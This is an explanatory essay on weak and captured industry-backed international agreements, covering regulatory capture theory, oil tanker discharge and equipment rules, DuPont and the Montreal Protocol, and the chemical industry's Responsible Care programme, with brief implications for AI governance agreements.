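# Industry-backed international agreements that ended up weak or captured, and what they imply for AI

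## What makes an agreement weak or captured, and why firms back rules on themselves

An industry-backed agreement is an international agreement or scheme that the main firms under its rules publicly support or helped to write. Governments and companies have made such agreements about oil tankers, chemicals, bank capital and aviation, and by late 2026 the developers of the most capable AI models had signed several of their own. The best-known disappointment is the Kimberley Process, a scheme backed by the diamond industry, in which governments certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebel movements. Global Witness, a campaign group that helped start it, left in 2011. How much to expect of the AI agreements depends partly on whether industry support generally goes with lax standards, how it leads to them, and in which cases it has not.

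### Weak design, weak enforcement and capture

"Weak" and "captured" describe different faults with different remedies, though critics use the words almost as synonyms. An imaginary treaty on a pollutant from smelters would be weak by design if governments set the ceiling at a level that nearly every smelter already meets. It would lack depth, which is how much an agreement changes what its members would otherwise have done. A narrow scope can have the same effect. If the definitions cover only copper smelters, lead smelters carry on as before, however low the ceiling.

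An agreement whose ceiling is low and covers everyone is still weak in enforcement if a breach has no consequences. Such agreements often rely on self-certification, in which the smelter declares that it complies and no independent party has to confirm it. A third-party audit brings in an outside body, though the smelter may still choose and pay the auditor. Even a proven breach may go unpunished under a consensus rule, which lets any single member block a change or a sanction.

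An agreement is captured when firms have shaped it to serve their own interests. A treaty may demand little simply because governments never wanted more, without any influence from firms. Industry can also capture a strict rule, as when established companies press for an expensive requirement that newcomers cannot meet. The remedy depends on what went wrong. Inspectors can fix the problem when a good agreement goes unenforced, but if firms shaped the text in their favor, they may well do the same to its replacement.

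### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. Readers have identified the article with the idea of regulatory capture ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in it.

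Stigler argued that an industry may seek four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary goods, and fixed prices. He expected firms to prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He tested his theory statistically using American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States set more generous limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This pattern is consistent with interest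 groups competing over the limits, but it does not show who asked for which limit. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are a stronger clue, because they allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the train.

A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. A deeper problem is that Stigler wanted to deduce a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object, with the economist Roger Noll, that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

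They define capture as a process, or the result of one, in which an industry by its own intent and action repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, in the law itself or in its application. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
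- evidence that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Evidence that an industry had a motive or benefited is not enough to prove that it captured its regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter shows only that one interested party predicted the railways could capture the Commission, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof that they had. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but even there the evidence of the industry's intent and action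 falls short.

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for proving capture, and they accept that it may miss real cases because efforts to influence a rule can be hard to document. For an international agreement, the aim its members declared when they signed it can stand in for the public interest. A series of drafts in which a stricter clause disappears after firms object to it would then be good evidence of capture. The industry taking part in the negotiations would be much weaker evidence.

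Stigler described firms that obtain rules to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss find another form, corrosive capture, more plausible for recent decades. In corrosive capture, firms loosen the rules, or their enforcement, below what the public interest would require, which produces weak agreements. In the most severe cases, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Carpenter and Moss suspect that milder cases, in which industry influence reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them, are much more common.

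The degree of capture matters because many writers go straight from capture to recommending deregulation. Dickinson (2026) argues similarly about AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and counts this among his reasons for relying on general common law instead of new statutes. His forecast rests on the incentives of a few well-organised firms facing a scattered public. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, those incentives justify looking for capture but do not prove it.

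### Why firms ask for rules

Firms sometimes back a mild scheme to make a stricter law less likely, a tactic known as pre-emption. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 units and has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected cost of 40. A voluntary scheme would cost 25. If the scheme cuts the chance of the law to 10%, the industry's total expected cost falls to 25 + 10 = 35, so the scheme is worthwhile. If it cuts the chance only to 20%, the total rises to 25 + 20 = 45, and the firms do better without the scheme. They break even if the chance falls to 15%.

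This calculation assumes that the money spent on the scheme is lost if the law comes anyway. If all of it counted towards compliance with the law, the 20% case would cost 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 40, and the industry would be indifferent between having the scheme and not having it. Either way, firms that reason like this want the cheapest scheme that will calm the demand for a law. A scheme that cost 10 and cut the chance of a law to 15% would have an expected total cost of 25, compared with 35 for the better scheme above. Firms will spend more when the threat of a law is serious. If the chance of a law were 80%, the industry would pay up to 70 for a scheme that cut it to 10%.

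*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a formal model of this kind. It adapts the theory of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market, replacing the competitor with citizens who might organise and lobby for a law. Organising is costly, so firms can prevent a law by cleaning up voluntarily until a political fight is no longer worth its cost to citizens. Data on toxic chemical releases support the model, because firms cut their releases when membership of conservation groups, the proxy for the threat of regulation, rose. The proxy is imperfect, since membership may also reflect greener customers and employees. Under certain conditions, once the costs of influencing policy are counted, self-regulation leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A pre-emptive scheme can thus be weaker than the law it displaced and still be better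 than a long fight with an uncertain outcome.

The tactic seems to work on the people who would otherwise demand a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Responses in an experiment are weaker evidence than votes on a bill, but they suggest why an industry would want all its companies to sign.

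A company that pays for safety on its own may lose orders to one that does not, and a common rule removes that worry. Firms that want equal terms for this reason also want the rule to cover every competitor, and they want it enforced, because a rule that only scrupulous firms obey leaves them worse off than before. They have less reason to want an ambitious rule, and are usually most comfortable with one set at the level they have already reached.

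A firm that hopes to raise its rivals' costs can even ask for very strict rules. The economist Bruce Yandle called the politics of this "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that favored bans on Sunday liquor sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Because both groups want the same law, a politician can easily serve both, and more regulation is the likely result.

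A law that favors large firms may still be a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory into a less absolute version that allows for this, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. American drug law requires companies to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, an expense that large, established companies can bear far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, and they led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither example shows that large firms wanted the rules because they burdened smaller competitors. Large American companies stopped asking for changes to a limit on workplace cotton dust after they had met it, which the economist Kip Viscusi attributed to the barrier that newcomers now faced. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could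 explain a stable rule just as well.

Firms may also back rules on themselves because they need to win back customers. Where buyers cannot judge how a producer behaves, a scandal at one company reduces sales at the others too, and a common certificate may repair the damage. This gives firms a reason to prefer strict rules only to the extent that buyers can tell a strict certificate from a lax one. If buyers cannot, self-certification under an attractive label brings in the same sales for less money, at least until the next scandal.

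An industry may have several of these motives at once, and its members may not share them. Its public support is therefore a poor guide to how strict any one agreement is, and only a large sample of agreements can show whether support is associated with weaker terms on average.

### Why a high rate of compliance may mean little

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains how judging an agreement by whether its members keep it can mislead. The paper responds to the "managerial" school, scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties although hardly anyone punishes breaches. These scholars concluded that enforcement matters little, and that negotiators should rely on transparency, technical and financial help, and better ways of settling disputes.

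Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. Its orchestras make about as few mistakes as those of a neighbouring district that cut nothing, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that orchestras with less rehearsal time choose easier music. States choose treaties in much the same way. They seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so existing treaties tend to be ones that members can easily keep. We therefore can't infer from high compliance with easy treaties how states would behave under a hard one.

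Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements, which demand more of their members, need heavier penalties for cheating. In their example, two countries each charge a tariff of 100% and consider a mutual cut. Each would gain in the short run by cheating while the other kept its word, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5% will hold if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation. Even if the retaliation lasts for ever, the largest cut that will hold is about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed pay-offs and on how much the countries value the future.

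The historical record gives this some support. SALT II, the arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues count even the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as shallow, because most of the cuts came before ratification. Trade cooperation did deepen, and penalties grew with it. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the panel's findings, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization reversed the consensus rule, so retaliation goes ahead unless the members unanimously reject it.

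By the same reasoning, frequent breaches can be a sign of ambition. Arms-control scholars regard the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s as both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the tonnage limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically, often in secret.

The argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what members would have done without an agreement. Downs and colleagues instead use the position at signature or the earlier trend as the baseline. By that measure, the late Cold War treaties on missiles and conventional forces are counterexamples, because they made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the baseline came from a Soviet system that was about to disappear. The reply is fair, but discounting counterexamples in this way makes the theory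 harder to refute. The argument also does not apply where members have nothing to gain by cheating, as with a technical standard that everyone wants to share.

The same reasoning applies to firms. When every signatory of an industry-backed scheme reports full compliance, we need to know what they were doing the year before they signed to tell whether the scheme changed anything. Self-certification makes the compliance figure even less informative, because the firms are then judging their own conduct.

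### Why global rules are more exposed

A single legislature, accountable to voters, set the truck limits in Texas. In *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), Mattli and Woods argue that special interests and small groups of powerful firms can hijack regulation most easily at the global level, where institutions are less transparent and less accountable. They do not consider this inevitable, and they ask under what conditions global rules can serve broader interests.

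How easily an agreement is captured depends partly on rules and procedures that anyone can inspect. Courts, a parliament and informed reporters watch a national regulator. An international body that meets twice a year behind closed doors avoids most of that scrutiny, and the only outsiders who follow its work closely may be the firms that can afford to send someone to every meeting. Capture is harder where others can read the drafts and compliance reports, and can complain to somebody with the power to act. A consensus rule makes capture easier, because an industry that wants to stop a reform then has to win over only one government.

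## Oil tankers and the ozone layer, 1969 to 1992

In the two decades after 1969, industry backed two sets of international environmental rules, with very different results. Oil companies helped write limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and the limits largely failed. DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), supported a treaty to restrict these chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. Within three years the treaty's members had agreed to stop producing CFCs altogether.

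### Load on top

An empty tanker takes on water as ballast to stay stable. Until the 1950s, captains filled some of the cargo tanks with seawater for this purpose and washed out the others, then pumped the oily mixture overboard before they reached port. The practice began when most cargoes were light refined products, which, according to the National Academies, people did not consider polluting because they evaporated quickly. But crude oil can stay afloat over long distances. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) explains that about 0.4% of a cargo clings to the tanks, which meant 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more each year, about twice as much as accidents released.

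In the 1960s the major oil companies promoted an alternative called load on top. The crew pumps the washings and dirty ballast into one tank, waits for the oil to float to the surface, and drains the water from underneath into the sea. At the next port, the crew loads the new cargo on top of the remaining oil. Blumer's *Scientific Aspects of the Oil Spill Problem* cites a Shell marine director's estimate that tank washing could have put 2.8 million tons of oil into the ocean in 1967 if no ship had used the method. By one estimate from the period, companies were already using it for about three-quarters of the crude oil shipped by sea.

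Governments based new discharge limits on this practice in 1969. The *Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* allowed a tanker to discharge oil only while under way and more than 50 miles from land. The tanker could release no more than 60 litres per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a ballast voyage.

The limit on total discharge allowed a tanker of 100,000 tons to release less than 7 tons of oil, a cut of more than 98% from the usual 400. The limit per mile alone would have let the ship discharge all 400 tons over about 7,500 miles. Mitchell judges that full compliance would have practically eliminated oil pollution from tankers. The limits were ambitious on paper, but companies that already used load on top properly had to do little more to meet them.

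Oil companies had played a major part in proposing these measures, to replace earlier rules that they thought impossible to obey. They also had a commercial reason, because the oil left in the tanks was worth money to the cargo's owner, often an oil company. Many of the ships belonged to independent firms whose crews had less reason to save the oil, and the limit on the total obliged those crews to keep it on board.

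Enforcement was much harder. The crew of a patrol aircraft might see a slick, but they could hardly measure how many litres per mile a ship had released. Within 50 miles of the coast, any visible trace of oil broke the rules, and the state that detected the offence could prosecute. Farther out, where the 60-litre limit applied, only the flag state, the country where the ship was registered, could prosecute. Inspectors at loading ports had the best chance of catching offenders, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly washed its oil into the sea. But those ports were in oil-exporting countries, which would have had to prosecute the ships that carried their exports, mostly to protect other countries' beaches.

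### Equipment that inspectors could see

During the 1970s the United States replaced Britain as the country pushing hardest for action. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes the United States as far more committed to environmental protection than Britain and far better able to influence others, with more than fifteen years of failed policies to learn from. The result was a set of equipment rules in MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, and in its 1978 protocol.

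Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so it never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude instead of seawater, which leaves less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 had to have one or the other. Those built between 1980 and 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built later needed both.

Most shipping states objected to requiring segregated tanks, which added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful operation under the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. On those figures, the limits were the cheaper way to protect the sea, provided that captains obeyed them. The shipping states gave way largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which would have cost even more. They acted like a firm that adopts a voluntary scheme to avoid a law, although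 the requirement they accepted was still a considerable burden.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, finds that compliance was dramatically higher with the equipment rules than with the discharge rules. The comparison is unusually clean because both kinds of rule applied to the same countries over the same period, and an owner could save money by breaking either. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to how governments had designed the rules. The high compliance does not suggest that the equipment rules were easy to meet, since owners had no commercial reason to spend $5 million on segregated tanks. But the two kinds of rule differed in several respects, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

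One of those respects was how easily an outsider could check compliance. Before a tanker sails, government surveyors can see whether the equipment is there, and so can a classification society, a private body that inspects ships against technical standards. Under the regulations that the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2016) describes, every oil tanker of 150 gross tonnage or more must carry a certificate that its structure and fittings meet MARPOL's requirements. Port officials can then compare the certificate with the ship. The U.S. Coast Guard set out procedures for boarding and examining both foreign and American tankers.

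Shipowners generally choose and pay their classification society, so these surveys have the conflict of interest common in third-party audits. Officials in any port can check the result themselves, which limits the damage. They could also detain a ship without the equipment until it no longer threatened the marine environment, and the owner would earn nothing from the ship during that time.

In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) credits the reduction in discharges to rules that prevented most violations. For example, a tanker that never carries ballast in its cargo tanks has no oily ballast to dump, even when no one is around to see it.

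### How DuPont came to support limits

Manufacturers used CFCs as refrigerants, aerosol propellants and solvents, and to make insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the stratospheric ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists settled the question. Its spokesmen warned that the industries concerned employed more than 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

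DuPont lost that argument in the United States. Makers of consumer products, led by Johnson Wax, began to abandon CFC aerosols in 1975, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned them for all but essential uses. European governments rejected the American approach, and US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. When the EPA proposed further controls in 1980, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them. The company was already urging that any new controls be international (Smith, 1998).

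The pressure eased in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of ozone depletion from 16% to between 2 and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a protocol to limit worldwide CFC emissions, though it still saw no immediate hazard at current levels. It also disclosed that substitutes could reach the market in volume within about five years if regulation or the market provided the incentive. This disclosure made it much harder for anyone in the industry to argue that a phase-out was impossible.

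Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont's conduct early in 1988 fits poorly with Smith's portrayal of the company as lobbying for a stronger treaty in this period. Three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused. Three weeks later, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the company announced that it would stop once substitutes became available.

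Between the two replies, the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific group that included one DuPont employee, had reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont's chairman cited the report in a letter to the senators but gave no date for ending production, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The company was still making some CFCs in 1995, though by its own account it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986.

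### Law, profit or science

DuPont's executives credited science for the company's 1988 decision. One told Congress that nobody had discussed what it would do to the company's finances during the week it was made. The timing partly supports them, since management decided within a week of the panel's report. But Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, date the company's real change of course to 1986, when the evidence was far less settled.

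That year, two of DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. But the company's public statement warned that the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. DuPont now gave that uncertainty as a reason to act, after ten years of treating it as a reason to wait.

The political risk had changed more. EPA officials were calling for an immediate cut of 85%. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry took decisive action. Under an American law, foreign producers would have kept selling for uses that their American competitors had lost, as they did in the 1970s. A treaty would bind those producers too, and DuPont preferred the treaty's weaker terms to a faster phase-out at home. Domestic regulation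 was still a threat in March 1988, when Congress was considering a bill that went further than the Montreal Protocol, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

DuPont also stood to make money from substitutes. CFCs had become a poor business, with after-tax operating income of about 3% of sales in the early 1980s by Smith's figures, and they brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company expected substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and few competitors had the skills to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs remained on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

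European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough. In 1980 it had patented a process for making the leading substitute, and Dialogue Earth reports that it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the Protocol. But its research spending suggests less confidence. Smith finds that DuPont spent a smaller share of sales on substitute research, less than half its company-wide average for research, until 1988, when the treaty had made a market for substitutes likely. DuPont probably saw the opportunity in 1986 but didn't yet have the products.

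The European companies offer a rough test of these explanations. They had the same science as DuPont and similar long-term interests in substitutes, but faced much less pressure from their own governments. They accepted a limit on production only if it left room for some growth. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) notes that France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. This suggests that the threat of law is the main reason DuPont moved first, although the Europeans still had an aerosol trade to protect. The three explanations are hard to separate completely, because alarm about the ozone hole made a law more likely, and the prospect of a law made substitutes worth developing.

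### How the ozone rules tightened

DuPont's support had depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no competitive advantage. The Protocol's trade rules addressed a similar worry about countries outside the treaty. They barred members from importing CFCs from non-members and provided for extending the ban to products containing CFCs. A company could not escape the limits by moving production to a non-member country, because it would lose its customers in every member country. The Kimberley Process later restricted the trade in rough diamonds to its members in much the same way.

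The Protocol also let members tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. They had to seek consensus first, but if they failed, the 1987 text allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if it represented at least half of the members' total consumption. These decisions, called adjustments, also bound the countries that had voted against them. Controls on a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

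Members used both procedures at London in 1990, where they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries with the cost. At Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996 and agreed the first controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that harm ozone less than CFCs do. Downs and colleagues called the Protocol shallow, which was a reasonable description of the original target but is harder to apply to a ban on all CFCs.

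Industry did not support every step. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which took the quotation from a later congressional report. The company had spent more than $45 million on substitutes in 1989 alone, and it kept working on them after the testimony. By 1991 its executives were encouraging the EPA to speed up.

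Falkner argues from this period that companies determined the pace of the treaty because they controlled the technology. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they relied on the chemical industry to tell them what was feasible. Their negotiating positions also followed their companies' investments. DuPont expanded production of transitional chemicals called HCFCs while it developed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. Britain's ICI moved to HFCs more decisively. European governments other than France's then campaigned for an early end to some of the transitional chemicals, while the United States, which had led the push against CFCs, became more cautious.

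This was real influence, and the large producers benefited from it. At London they avoided any obligation to license their technology, which left small producers in developing countries at a disadvantage. But DuPont also suffered several setbacks. Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs in 1990 and voted for an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC, despite the company's objections. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent. An industry that had captured the regime would presumably have prevented at least the tax and the ban.

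HFCs turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the Protocol's members agreed at Kigali to cut HFC use by 80% or more over the next three decades. American producers, including Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported the Kigali Amendment. As in 1986, they had costlier replacements to sell. The amendment took effect in 2019, the US Senate approved it in 2022, and more than 150 countries have joined.

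### Why the results differed

Differences in what inspectors and governments could observe explain the success or failure of these rules better than industry support does. Industry backed both the failed tanker discharge limits and the successful Montreal Protocol, while most shipping states opposed the equipment rules that worked. The Protocol limits how much of a chemical each country produces and trades, not how much leaks from millions of refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments could track output because fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC manufacturing and the industry already had a reliable reporting system. Leaks would have been as hard to monitor as captains' discharges on the open sea.

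The threat of stricter rules also differed between the cases. Shipping states accepted segregated tanks to avoid a double-hull requirement, and DuPont accepted a treaty to avoid an American law. In 1969, by contrast, the oil companies were replacing rules they disliked with rules they had helped design.

The 1969 limits were also hard to change, and they came into force only in 1978, after enough governments had ratified them. By contrast, an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, so members could update the treaty as the science and the substitutes developed.

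The Montreal Protocol had all of these advantages and the discharge limits had none, so comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered most. The equipment rules provide a little more evidence. They imposed visible duties backed by a credible threat, and compliance was high even though most of the shipping states that had to apply the rules had opposed them.

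## Chemical firms and banks that assessed themselves, 1985 to 2017

Two other international schemes relied on firms to assess themselves, whereas a port official could see whether a tanker had segregated ballast tanks. Chemical companies graded their own progress under Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that began in Canada in 1985. Basel II, a 2004 agreement on how much capital banks must hold, let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. Economists have since checked both schemes against records of emissions, accidents and unpaid loans, so the schemes offer unusually good evidence on self-assessment.

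### From Canada to more than 70 economies

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured how public opinion of the company varied with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the programme of the same name to this finding. The Canadian chemical producers' association had written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but several members were reluctant to sign it, partly because their lawyers feared a judge might hold them to it after an accident.

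In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed an estimated 8,000 people within two weeks. The association's board met immediately and voted unanimously to make the commitment compulsory for members, according to the association's own history, CIAC's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. Canada was reviewing its law on toxic chemicals, and the association also hoped that voluntary action would forestall tighter rules. The government strengthened its controls anyway, in a new environmental protection act.

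The US Chemical Manufacturers Association took up Responsible Care in 1988, and an international council of chemical associations, ICCA, began to promote it elsewhere. By 2000 the industry had versions of it in 45 countries. ICCA now counts more than 70 economies and over 90 of the world's 100 largest chemical companies.

These national programmes had little in common beyond the name and general principles. Canada introduced external verification in 1994, and its association once asked a company to leave for neglecting its duties to the public. In many other countries, a company could belong to the national association without joining the programme. ICCA (2002) required each association to develop a credible way to verify its members' conduct, but Moffet and colleagues found that many programmes in developing countries still had none.

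### Codes without targets or outside checks

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The American association required its members to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified the procedures and staff companies needed but set no limits on emissions. The pollution code, for instance, called for an "ongoing reduction" in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Companies chose their own targets, much as AI developers later wrote their own risk thresholds.

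Each year a company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to verify it. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

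Outsiders had trouble getting even the information that the codes obliged companies to disclose. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 participating facilities with nine questions about their policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced a review by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes this as unsurprising, because the peer reviewers did not audit the companies or look for breaches of regulations.

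### What happened to pollution

Falling emissions alone are weak evidence that the programme worked. Canadian members cut theirs by 63% between 1992 and 1999, but they also faced new reporting rules, legal limits on some chemicals and a separate government-sponsored scheme.

The Environmental Protection Agency had required American factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the programme, so members could be compared with similar companies outside it. King and Lenox collected reports up to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

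Companies with high emissions for their size and industry were more likely to be members in 1990. From then on, members' scores improved more slowly than those of other firms. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the usual variation in a firm's yearly improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer significant. This second test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, when membership rose only from 130 firms to 160. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

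Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and the decline sped up mostly among firms outside the programme. By the study's firm-level estimate, the annual rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's environmental benefit, because the programme also improved the conduct of non-members.

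Companies also chose whether to join, which could distort the results. If those that found pollution hard to reduce joined to get advice, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem in a larger sample of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect emissions at the plant they were studying. For example, strict local regulators in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow moved cleaner technology between the two plants, so they also ran statistical tests of the assumption that these influences had no direct effect on emissions.

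They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase equalled three to four years of that decline. The size of the increase is less certain than the absence of a reduction. An earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, with a smaller sample, also found no reduction from membership on average, but it found increases, of 7 to 9%, in only some of its calculations.

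King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because a shared label makes clean and dirty companies harder to tell apart. A dirty company that joins can point to the codes when neighbours or regulators complain, and once the pressure eases it has less reason to spend money on cutting pollution. The political scientist Michael Givel, who studied the American association's confidential documents, went further and called the programme a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The emissions data are consistent with that view, but they would look the same if managers had sincerely adopted codes that were too weak.

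### Accidents were different

Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years as the pair's pollution article. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Membership reduced these accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3.

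That estimate accounts for companies' choice to join by using regulatory pressure over pollution as an outside influence on the decision. A simpler method, matching members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would avoid $180 million in losses a year. Both estimates show a reduction, but the first is more than four times the second, so the headline figure of 69% warrants caution.

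The most likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that a serious accident is expensive for the company itself. An explosion can destroy equipment and stop production, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A manager who learns a safer procedure at an industry workshop has good reason to use it even if nobody checks. Self-assessment is less of a problem when a firm bears most of the harm from its own failures.

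The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the programme mainly helped firms that joined early, soon after Bhopal, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Adding an outside certifier

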